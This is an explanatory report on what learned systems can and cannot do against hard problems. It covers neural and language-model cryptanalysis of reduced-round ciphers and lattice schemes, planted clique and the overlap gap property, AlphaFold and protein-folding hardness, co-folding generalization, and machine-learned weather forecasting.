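Ciphers such as AES repeat a simple scrambling step, called a round, many times. Researchers test these ciphers by attacking versions with fewer rounds.

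In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a neural network on Speck32/64, a small cipher with 22 rounds. He encrypted pairs of messages that differed in a fixed way, and the network had to distinguish the resulting pairs from random ones. Its accuracy fell from about 93% after five rounds to about 62% after seven and 51% after eight, barely better than guessing. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) describes how the seven-round network supported an attack on 11 rounds.

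Researchers can also use patterns found by networks in conventional attacks. In *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (2025), a pattern that a network found over seven rounds led to an attack on 15 of the 32 rounds of the cipher SKINNY-64-64, one more than before. Each extra round makes the remaining pattern fainter, so a network needs more data to detect it, and designers can add rounds with little extra computation.

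Language models have since found attacks by doing mathematics instead of learning from encrypted samples. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview found an unexpected symmetry in the lattice behind HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. This cut the estimated number of steps needed to attack the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The number of steps still grows exponentially with key size, so larger keys remain impractical to attack, but Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

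The same model sped up the best attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800. That attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it can't be run in practice, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. The model also broke 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic had not yet published the details, but a complete attack that recovers random keys is easy to check by running it.

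### When the assumptions weaken

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its models, for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM. ML-KEM uses module lattices, whose numbers come in blocks with extra algebraic structure that makes the scheme faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by outside cryptographers, explains that for a fixed number of blocks, the algorithm's running time grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the block size. Cryptographers had expected much faster growth.

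ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and adds blocks to increase security. At that size, the new algorithm is far slower than older attacks, and CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest version. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers, or in quantum attacks on lattices without the extra structure. The theorem for module lattices relies only on the hardness of worst-case module lattice problems, so the result makes that assumption less credible, but it doesn't break any deployed scheme.

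Gao, Han and Hu (2026) worked with language models on attacks for ordinary computers. In *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, they proved that, for schemes like ML-KEM with growing keys and small secrets, an attack takes about 2^(n/(2 ln ln n)) steps, where n is now the length of the secret. This is subexponential, but ln ln n grows very slowly, from about 1.8 at n = 512 to 2.6 at n = 1,000,000. They don't claim the attack makes any current key easier to break.

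The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also seems to matter only for impractically large inputs, and its effect on theory may be small too. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) treat the refutation as correct but show that many results that relied on the hypothesis still hold, almost unchanged, under a weaker assumption from 1990. The assumption is that no algorithm solves SAT formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero.

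### Attacks that avoid the hard problem

Attackers usually don't need to solve the mathematical problem. They may be able to exploit a mistake in the program or information leaked by the device running it. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) compares such leaks to wear on the 1, 5, 8 and 0 keys of a keypad. Someone who notices the wear has far fewer codes to try, although they still don't know the order of the digits. Similarly, the time a computer takes to do a calculation can depend on the secret key, so measuring that time can reveal information about the key.

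Machine learning is good at finding such patterns in noisy measurements, and researchers have used it this way for more than a decade. In 2023 a neural network helped to analyse leakage from a particular implementation of Kyber. Some news reports claimed that AI had broken Kyber, but the underlying lattice problem was untouched. Hardness results assume that an attacker sees only the official inputs and outputs, so they give no protection against these attacks. Programmers can often prevent them without changing the cipher.

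### Planted clique

Some random problems seem hard even though nobody designed them to be. Suppose a network has a million people, and any two of them are friends with probability one half. The largest group of mutual friends (a clique) will almost certainly have fewer than 40 members. Now pick 100 people at random and make them all friends with one another. The planted clique problem is to find them.

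The clique can be identified in principle because no other group of that size exists. One could find it by checking every group of 40 people, but there are about 10¹⁹² such groups. It would be faster to look for people with unusually many friends. However, each person has about 500,000 friends, give or take 500, and belonging to the clique adds only about 50, which is too few to distinguish from that variation. A clique of 10,000 would add about 5,000, enough for its members to stand out. Better methods can find cliques as small as roughly √n members in a network of n people, or about 1,000 here, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for much smaller ones.

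*The Landscape of the Planted Clique Problem* (2019) compares the problem's role in the theory of average-case hardness to SAT's role in worst-case theory. Researchers show that other statistical problems are hard by reducing planted clique to them. But the hardness of planted clique is itself an assumption, and it isn't known to follow from P ≠ NP.

### The overlap gap property

Without a proof that covers all algorithms, researchers try to rule out large families of them. One way is to use the overlap gap property. A random problem has this property if any two near-optimal solutions are either very similar or very different.

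A simple example is to find a large independent set, a group of nodes with no links between them, in a random network with few links per node. Suppose an algorithm is stable, which means that a small change to the network changes its answer only slightly. The argument against it goes like this:

1. Take two unrelated random networks, and turn the first into the second by redrawing a few links at a time.
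2. Run the algorithm after every change. Its first and last answers have little in common, because the networks are unrelated.
3. Since each change alters the answer only slightly, some answer along the way must overlap with the first one by an intermediate amount.
4. If the overlap gap property holds for all the networks along the way, no two near-optimal solutions overlap by that amount. So at least one of the algorithm's answers is not near-optimal.

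This applies to local algorithms, which decide whether to include a node by looking only at its surroundings up to a fixed distance. They can find independent sets about half as large as the largest. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) reports that the first proof limited them to about 85% of the maximum, and a later one lowered the limit to 50%, the level they reach. A graph neural network with a fixed number of rounds is also a local algorithm, so training would not get it past this limit on large networks of this kind.

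*Densest Subgraphs of a Dense Erdös-Rényi Graph. Asymptotics, Landscape and Universality* (2022) proves a form of the overlap gap property for planted clique. In that problem, any group with enough links among its members shares either many members with the hidden clique or very few. According to *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021), an overview, every random problem then known to appear hard had the property.

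However, some problems with the property are easy. Random systems of linear equations modulo 2 can have it, and elimination solves them quickly. The argument doesn't apply to elimination because elimination isn't stable, since changing one equation can change the whole solution. The same instability makes elimination useless when the equations contain errors, as in the example with 17. The version with errors modulo 2 is called noisy parity, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

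## Protein structure prediction

Protein structure prediction is the best-known case of a learned system finding a shortcut that usually works on a task people had called intractable. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Theorists proved a version of the folding problem NP-hard in the 1990s, and measuring one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes in a blind test about as accurately as experiments measure them.

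### Folding on a grid

The proofs concern the HP model, a simplified model of proteins with only two kinds of amino acid. H is hydrophobic, meaning it avoids water, and P is not. The chain lies on a grid with at most one amino acid per point, and neighbours in the chain occupy neighbouring points. A folding's score is the number of pairs of H's that are neighbours on the grid but not in the chain. The problem is to find the folding with the highest score, which represents the lowest energy.

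Blopig's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* gives HPPH as the simplest interesting chain. It scores 0 when laid out straight and 1 when bent into a square, because the bend brings its two H's together. Longer chains quickly become difficult, since a chain of 100 amino acids has more than 10⁴⁰ possible foldings on a flat grid.

Berger and Leighton (1998), in *Protein folding in the hydrophobic-hydrophilic (HP) model is NP-complete*, proved the problem hard on a three-dimensional grid. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998), in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*, proved the same for a flat one. Their proof starts with a map of n towns and asks whether a route between two given towns can visit every other town exactly once. This is a close relative of the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The proof turns the map into a folding problem as follows:

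1. Give each town a code of 8n binary digits. The codes of two towns differ in 3.5n places if a road joins them, and in 4n places if none does.
2. For each town, make many chains that consist mostly of H's. Each chain also contains two copies of the town's code, with H for 1 and P for 0.
3. H's score best when they form a solid square, so in a very good folding the chains have to lie side by side, like planks.
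4. Wherever neighbouring chains have different codes, an H lies next to a P and the score falls. The order of the planks is a route through the towns, and the loss is smallest when a road joins each town to the next.

With ten towns, a valid route causes 2 × 35 × 9 = 630 mismatches, and any other order causes at least 640. Someone who could find the best folding could therefore tell whether a valid route exists. A more complicated version of the proof joins all the chains into one.

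For ten towns, the construction uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ chains, each with more than 10⁶⁵ amino acids, whereas titin, the largest known human protein, has about 35,000. The reduction is still valid because the chain length grows only polynomially with n, but it doesn't show whether chains of a few hundred amino acids are hard to fold.

The hardness result also does not rule out finding good foldings that fall short of the best. In *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal*, William Hart and Sorin Istrail had already described fast algorithms for the HP model that guarantee at least three-eighths of the best possible score.

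### A different question about natural proteins

Biologists want to know the shape of a particular natural protein, and rarely need the lowest-energy folding of an arbitrary chain. *Long Proteins with Unique Optimal Foldings in the H-P Model* (Aichholzer, Bremner and colleagues) states two widely accepted premises about natural proteins: the natural shape has the lowest possible energy, and usually only one shape does. Arbitrary chains in the HP model, by contrast, often have many lowest-energy foldings.

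Evolution helps to explain the difference. A protein that folded into a different shape each time would usually be useless to the cell, so natural selection tends to remove it. Natural proteins also have relatives, because genes pass down through many species. A gene's sequence changes along the way, but the protein's shape usually changes much less. Comparing the relatives' sequences can therefore reveal information about the shape that is harder to get from a single sequence.

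For decades, researchers tried to predict protein shapes by simulating the physical forces between atoms. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains that this was very difficult even for moderate-sized proteins, because the simulations need too much computation and the models of the forces aren't accurate enough. AlphaFold 2 instead relies mostly on the evolutionary record.

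### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

The most useful clue is correlated mutation. Suppose the 12th amino acid in a chain has a positive charge and the 47th has a negative one, and the two touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes the 47th positive, the two repel and the protein becomes less stable. A second mutation that makes the 12th negative restores the attraction. Among thousands of related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which suggests they are close in space even though 34 other amino acids lie between them in the chain.

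AlphaFold 2 uses this clue along with others:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up, so that each column shows how one position varies between relatives.
2. It looks for relatives whose shapes are already known from experiments and takes distances between amino acids from them. These known shapes are called templates.
3. It builds one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids. A network of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, repeatedly updates each table using the other.
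4. Some of these updates work on three amino acids at a time. If A is within 5 ångströms of B and B is within 5 of C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) This helps to make the pair table consistent with a single three-dimensional shape.
5. A second network starts with all the amino acids at the same point and moves and rotates each one into place. It can temporarily break the chain, which makes it easier to correct one part without disturbing the rest.
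6. The result goes back through the whole network several times. AlphaFold 2 then outputs the position of every atom except the hydrogens, with a confidence score for each amino acid.

DeepMind trained the network on protein shapes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results. It then used the network to predict shapes for about 350,000 other sequences, and trained a new network on the confident predictions and the experimental data.

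AlphaFold 2 never searches for the fold with the lowest energy. It uses a standard physical model to make small corrections to the final shape, but Jumper and colleagues found that these corrections remove unrealistic bond geometry without making the prediction more accurate.

AlphaFold 2's fixed weights resemble advice in the complexity-theory sense, but it also takes related sequences as input, and these depend on the protein in question. They give it information about each instance that a solver for the HP model doesn't get.

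Some later systems do not search for related sequences. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* describes two, ESMFold and OmegaFold, which use a language model trained on protein sequences. Much of the evolutionary information is then in the model's weights instead of its input. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It relies less on related sequences and produces atom positions by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Other groups have built similar systems, including Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom. Researchers call them co-folding models because they jointly predict the structures of the protein and the molecule bound to it.

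### Did evolution show that the problem was tractable?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, has argued that this success was predictable. Natural proteins fold reliably, and new ones that do so have evolved repeatedly. He takes this as evidence that the relation between a protein's sequence and its shape is regular enough for a machine to learn, given enough data. He has also argued that nothing that physically happens on Earth, including protein folding in a cell, can be NP-hard.

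The last claim confuses a problem with its instances. The fact that cells fold particular proteins quickly doesn't show whether the general problem is NP-hard. *A Firefly-Inspired Method for Protein Structure Prediction in Lattice Models* quotes an estimate by Finkelstein and Badretdinov that the slowest folding time for n amino acids is roughly e^(n^(2/3)) nanoseconds, with some uncertainty in the exponent. This is about 2 seconds for 100 amino acids and about 900 years for 300. If the estimate is roughly right, short chains can fold in seconds even though the worst-case time grows almost exponentially. (Many longer proteins consist of smaller parts that fold more or less separately.)

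Yudkowsky's argument from evolution is stronger, but evolution's success didn't show how much data or computation a prediction would need. A protein can fold easily in water and still have a shape that is hard to predict. Natural proteins were just as regular when physical simulations were failing to predict their shapes.

A critic on the forum LessWrong argues that AlphaFold 2 didn't solve the general folding problem. The critic says that evolution spent billions of years selecting a small, highly structured class of sequences, with perhaps a few thousand basic shapes, and that the network stores information about that class. The critic concludes that a solver specialised to this class is "guaranteed to fail" on other sequences.

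The first part is a reasonable description of AlphaFold 2, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If P differs from NP, every efficient algorithm for the HP model fails to find the best folding of some chains. We can't infer from this which chains those are, how common they are or whether any of them is short enough to exist in nature. A network trained on natural proteins might do well on many others, because the same physical forces act on all of them. A chain with no stable shape has no single correct structure to predict. We therefore need experiments to find out how far the network generalizes.

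Yudkowsky says that in 2008 he argued only that a superintelligence could predict the structures of proteins it had chosen because they fold predictably. Worst-case hardness is not an objection to this claim, because a designer can avoid the hard cases.

### Proteins outside the training set

CASP14, a blind test held in 2020, used proteins whose shapes were not yet public. AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

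Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains added to the Protein Data Bank after its training data ended, excluding any that shared more than 40% of their sequence with a possible template from the training set. The median error was still only 1.46 Å. AlphaFold also correctly predicted how the parts of a 2,180-amino-acid chain fit together, although no relative of that protein had a known structure.

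A 40% limit doesn't remove every familiar shape, because proteins with less in common can still fold the same way. But Jumper and colleagues report that the accuracy extends to new folds, so AlphaFold 2 can do more than copy the nearest known structure.

AlphaFold does worse on orphan proteins, which have few or no known relatives. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* warns that predictions from fewer than about 30 related sequences may be less accurate. Orphan proteins are also products of evolution, so how well the network does depends partly on how much information is available, not only on whether evolution selected the protein.

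Designed proteins have no evolutionary history, yet many fold as planned, and designers routinely use AlphaFold 2 to check a candidate's shape before making it. This is some evidence that prediction succeeds outside the class of natural proteins, but the sample is biased. Designers favour regular, very stable shapes and discard candidates whose predicted shape doesn't match the plan. Success on these proteins supports Yudkowsky's claim about chosen cases better than it supports any claim about arbitrary chains.

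Predicted shapes have also helped find molecules that bind to a protein. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) describes earlier searches that used either AlphaFold 2 predictions or experimental structures determined after AlphaFold 2's training data ended. It reports that the two approaches found similar numbers of new binding molecules, of similar quality.

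### Proteins with two shapes

Some natural proteins can take more than one shape with the same sequence. These fold-switching proteins rearrange part of their structure, often when they bind to another molecule. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested whether several versions of AlphaFold could predict both shapes of 92 such proteins. Both shapes of each protein were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data.

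The more than 280,000 predictions included both shapes for only 32 of the 92 proteins. AlphaFold 3 on its own predicted both shapes for seven. The best single method, AF-cluster, predicted both for 18. It divides the related sequences into groups and makes a prediction from each group, because some groups may contain a clearer signal of the second shape.

A lack of information doesn't fully explain these failures. An earlier analysis had found correlated mutations for both shapes in 56 of the proteins, but AlphaFold 2 missed one of the shapes in 35 of those. The confidence scores were also a poor guide to which predictions were right. About 30% of all AF-cluster's predictions matched neither known shape, and the figure was nearly 70% among its most confident predictions. Jumper and colleagues had found that the confidence score was a good guide to accuracy for ordinary proteins.

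Chakravarty and colleagues also tried seven fold switchers whose second shape became known after training. In about 280,000 further predictions, they found both shapes for only one of the seven. That success rate is low, but seven proteins are too few to show that the training data made the difference. If the true success rate were still 35%, one success or none would happen about 23% of the time.

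Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, tested the role of the training data more directly. They predicted eight fold switchers with CFold, a version of the AlphaFold 2 network trained on a more limited set of structures. They attribute AlphaFold 2's success on such proteins largely to structures it had seen in training. A 2026 review, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, still finds that deep learning models readily predict a protein's main shape but often miss the alternatives.

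### Binding to unfamiliar molecules

The exact position of a small molecule in a protein matters for drug discovery. On PoseBusters, a common test of predicting this position, AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of molecules within 2 Å of the right position, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. But many of the test cases resembled the training data.

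Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, built a larger test called Runs N' Poses. It contains 2,600 protein complexes released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. They scored each complex from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the training data. A complex scores high only if some training example has a similar molecule in a similar position in a similar pocket. 87% of PoseBusters complexes scored above 50.

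All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. They usually found the right pocket and predicted its shape well, but they often put the molecule in the wrong position inside it. They did somewhat better on molecules that occur in many different proteins, and these molecules accounted for most of the successes at low similarity.

Škrinjar and colleagues ran a control to test whether unfamiliar cases are inherently harder. They gave a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physical forces, the protein's true shape and the location of the pocket. It did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the low-similarity cases are not unusually difficult as physical problems. This control isn't a practical alternative, because in real use the protein's exact shape with the molecule bound is unknown. When they gave the program shapes predicted by AlphaFold 3 instead,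 its accuracy also depended on similarity.

Another comparison tested a simple method that copied the molecule from the most similar training example into the new protein, with small adjustments. On familiar cases, this method came quite close to AlphaFold 3 when only the molecule's position was scored.

Boltz-2 had over 25,000 more Protein Data Bank entries available for training than Boltz-1. As a result, more of the test cases resembled its training data, but accuracy on the rest didn't noticeably improve.

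### Removing the binding site

A model that had learned the physics of binding should respond when someone destroys the place where a molecule binds. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this on CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They changed the 11 amino acids that touch ATP in three ways:

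- replacing them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attraction;
- replacing them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and hydrophobic and fills the pocket;
- replacing each with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

They also simulated the physics to check that the changes would prevent binding. In the simulations, ATP bound with a probability of 61% in the original protein, 42% in the glycine version and 0% in the other two. The glycine version is therefore a weak test, since ATP might still bind there, and the other two are much clearer tests.

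All four co-folding models in the study tended to leave ATP in or near its original place. In several predictions, atoms overlapped in physically impossible ways. The training data included CDK2 with ATP, but most of the models made the same mistake on a MEK1 complex that was not in the training data.

Masters and colleagues then altered 285 complexes in the same three ways and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among its confident predictions, 78% put the molecule in the right place before the changes, and 42% to 52% still put it there afterwards, depending on the change. The changes affected many predictions, but far fewer than they should have.

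This happens partly because changing 11 amino acids in a chain of about 300 barely affects the search for related proteins, so the model still receives sequences and templates from proteins that do bind ATP. Evolutionary data makes natural proteins easier to predict, but it is misleading here because the altered protein never evolved.

The models responded better to some changes in the molecule itself. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks the bonds that hold glucose in the protein's pocket. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, although in the physical simulation glucose still had an 81% probability of being bound. Apparently, the models had learned something about which molecules fit, but their predictions were not reliable enough to replace a physical calculation.

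### The 2026 results

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, announced its IsoDDE system in *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. The company says IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the Runs N' Poses cases with similarity scores of 20 or less. Dubach, a blogger, puts the accuracy at 50% for IsoDDE and roughly 23% for AlphaFold 3.

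These are the company's own numbers. IsoDDE is proprietary, and Scientific American reports that scientists who build open tools have to guess how it works. The comparison is also fair only if IsoDDE's training data ended before the test complexes became public, which outsiders can't easily verify.

Even AlphaFold 3's 23% success rate on unfamiliar cases doesn't fit the claim that a specialised solver must fail on them, although many of its successes involve common molecules. If IsoDDE's figure holds up, a large share of AlphaFold 3's failures came from its own limits and not from the hardness of the problem. But IsoDDE would still get half of these cases wrong, and a chemist working on a new kind of drug would need laboratory measurements to identify the wrong predictions.

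## Forecasting physical systems without simulating every step

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how its atoms move as it folds. Weather forecasters would like a similar shortcut, but the atmosphere never settles into a final shape, so they have to predict its state at a particular time. Any of three obstacles can prevent an accurate prediction. Forecasters may not fully know the physical laws involved, as with some processes inside clouds. They may know the laws but be unable to measure the starting state precisely enough. Or they may know both and still need an impractical amount of computation to produce the forecast.

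### How errors grow in a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A simple example is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, then subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. Starting from 1/7, the rule gives 2/7, then 4/7, then 1/7 again, because 8/7 − 1 = 1/7.

Suppose we measure the starting number as 0.143. The error is only about 0.00014, but it doubles at every step. After 11 steps it is about 0.29, and the forecast is useless. If we measure a thousand times more precisely and get 0.142857, the error takes only ten more steps to reach about the same size.

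If a forecast error starts at size e and doubles every T days, it reaches size E after T × log₂(E/e) days. Making e a thousand times smaller adds T × log₂(1,000), or about 10T, days. If errors double every two days, that gives about 20 more days of useful forecasts, and another 20 would require making the initial error a thousand times smaller again.

A chaotic system can still be easy to compute. If we know that the starting number is exactly 1/7, the sequence repeats every three steps, so we can say at once that the number after a million steps is 2/7. But if we only know that it is close to 0.143, no algorithm can supply the missing digits. (People can sometimes control a system that they can't forecast, as a later section explains.)

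The atmosphere is harder to forecast than the formula suggests, because errors in small-scale motions grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. If one improvement in measurement adds four days to the forecast, and each later improvement adds half as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed eight days. Researchers call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary exponential growth of errors.

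### Wolfram's argument from computational irreducibility

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that prediction can be impossible in practice even with perfect measurements. His main examples are cellular automata. A simple one is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates all the cells at once, based on each cell's own value and those of its neighbours. We know the rule and the starting row exactly, so the only obstacle to predicting a later row is the computation.

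Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) argues that AI can never completely "solve science". Wolfram regards everything that happens in nature as a kind of computation. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the computations that people or AI systems perform are at most as sophisticated as nature's. So we can't expect to systematically predict what a system will do with less computation than the system itself uses, and often we have to do just as much. He calls such behaviour computationally irreducible. He accepts that every irreducible system also has "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that we can predict with little computation, and he thinks AI will help to find them.

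The principle is a conjecture. Even if it is true, two systems capable of the same computations can need very different numbers of steps for a particular computation, so the principle alone doesn't show that any given system lacks a shortcut.

Wolfram also trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters to predict the second half of a cellular automaton's run from the first half. The training data was 32 million runs of an automaton 64 cells wide. The network usually got the simple regions right, but in the complicated regions its predictions were often roughly right and wrong in the details. More training helped, though the improvement seemed to be levelling off. He trained a different network on the three-body problem, which is to predict how three objects move under one another's gravity, and it also did well only on fairly simple paths. Wolfram takes these results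 as further evidence of irreducibility.

A neural network's failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists, because a network can miss one that does. In the cellular automaton rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. The patterns look complicated, but after 1,024 steps a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start, and otherwise 0. The same is true for any power of two, and a few such jumps can be combined to reach any other number of steps. Neural networks often struggle to learn odd-or-even rules of this kind, so a network might well fail on rule 90 too.

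The experiment was also too small to test whether a shortcut saves work. Running the rule directly for another 64 rows of 64 cells takes 4,096 simple updates, far less arithmetic than one pass through Wolfram's network, and is perfectly accurate. This network didn't learn the automaton's detailed behaviour from examples, but a larger network, or one that could write and run code, might have done so.

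### What theorists have proved about rule 110

Complexity theorists have proved a more precise version of Wolfram's claim for another cellular automaton, rule 110. As Cook (2009) describes the rule in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. A single 1 surrounded by 0s grows to the left, giving 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

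Predicting one cell after t steps takes at most about t² updates, so the problem is in P. We could give each cell its own processor and update a whole row at once, but a million steps would still take a million rounds. Theorists say that a problem parallelises well if a polynomial number of processors can solve it in a number of rounds bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so a method that needed the cube of that would finish in about 8,000 rounds instead of a million.

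Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting rule 110's state after a given number of steps is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for doing it is unlikely to exist. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P reduces to it by a procedure that parallelises well. If predicting rule 110 parallelised well, every problem in P would too. Most theorists think some problems in P do not, though nobody has proved it.

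The proof depends on how efficiently rule 110 can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Cook had already shown that it can imitate any Turing machine, but his method seemed to need exponentially many steps. Neary and Woods reduced this to polynomially many. With an exponential slowdown, a million steps of rule 110 might correspond to only about 20 steps of the Turing machine, and it would not be surprising if those could be predicted quickly. The ability to imitate any Turing machine is therefore not enough to rule out shortcuts, although *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) treats it as sufficient.

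P-completeness is a worst-case result, so many starting rows may be easy to predict. It also doesn't rule out moderate savings. For example, we could build a table that lists, for every possible block of 30 cells, the state of the middle ten cells ten steps later. Those ten cells depend only on the block, so this table of about a billion entries would let us jump ahead ten steps at a time. Wolfram believes that irreducibility rules out large parallel speed-ups for rule 110 and for another automaton, rule 30, but he acknowledges in his notes on Wolfram Science that there is no known way to establish this for certain.

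Similar results exist for models closer to physics. In *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* (1997), Moore proved that predicting a majority-vote cellular automaton is P-complete in three or more dimensions. Each cell in this system takes the value that most of its neighbours have, which resembles a simple model of a magnet at zero temperature.

Forecasters rarely need every detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks and replaced each block with a single cell. They looked for a rule for the blocks that gives the same result as running the original rule and grouping the cells afterwards. They found such rules even for automata that Wolfram considers irreducible. Rule 110 turned into a much simpler, predictable system, according to *Interdisciplinarity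 in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008). The method only helps if the blocks keep the information that people want.

### How learned weather models work

Weather forecasts also describe a system in blocks, giving average conditions over areas many kilometres wide. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of physics to calculate how the air in each grid cell changes over a few minutes, then repeats this until it reaches the forecast day. Clouds and gusts smaller than a grid cell need separate approximate formulas, which are a major source of error.

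A learned model replaces this calculation with a neural network:

1. It starts with an estimate of the current temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at many heights around the world.
2. The network predicts the same quantities at a later time, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead.
3. The prediction goes back into the network as the next starting state. With six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes, while a physics-based model with ten-minute steps would need 1,440.
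4. To show how uncertain the forecast is, forecasters repeat the process with small variations. The resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble.

Most of these networks learn from about 40 years of data such as ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Like the other trained systems in this report, they therefore reuse decades of measurement and computation. They also usually rely on a physics-based system to estimate each forecast's starting state from current observations.

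### Accuracy and cost

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned ensemble alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that the learned system was up to 20% more accurate on many measures. It produced forecasts over ten times faster and used about a thousandth of the energy. One forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. But the learned system had a coarser grid, at 31 km compared with 9 km for the physics-based one, and ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* notes that it did worse high in the atmosphere.

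Tropical cyclones are a harder test because, although large-scale winds mostly determine a cyclone's path, its strength also depends on small-scale processes near its centre. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson et al., 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google system trained on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. Its forecasts of a cyclone's position five days ahead were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Its forecasts of maximum wind speed three days ahead were about 7 km/h more accurate than those of a specialised American physics-based model.

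The developers ran these tests themselves, but forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center already use the system. Physics-based models remain useful. The average of the Center's existing models predicted wind speeds several days ahead more accurately than WeatherNext Cyclones alone.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, independently tested other learned models. Google's FGN model predicted the path more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones from 2025. However, FGN and an earlier Google model, GenCast, tended to underestimate the strongest winds, which the physics-based ensemble estimated more accurately. This is partly because both Google models were trained on ERA5, which also underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones.

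### Why learned models miss the butterfly effect

Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that tiny changes to the starting state grow more slowly in learned models of the atmosphere than in physics-based ones, which suggests that the learned models haven't captured the physics. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues confirmed the slower growth in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) and looked for the cause. Learned models are still chaotic, since small errors grow exponentially in them, but they lack the much faster initial growth of very small errors that occurs in physics-based models.

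Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations that imitates the atmosphere's mix of scales. Its eight slow variables represent large-scale weather, and its 256 fast ones represent small-scale motions. They trained 12 networks with the same design on different parts of the data. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable at every time step had rapid error growth like that of the real equations, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

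Leaving out detail seems to improve the forecasts. A network trained on coarse data can learn the average effect of small-scale motions on the large scale without tracking each motion, so it avoids the errors that tracking would introduce. The block rules of Israeli and Goldenfeld similarly avoid following every cell.

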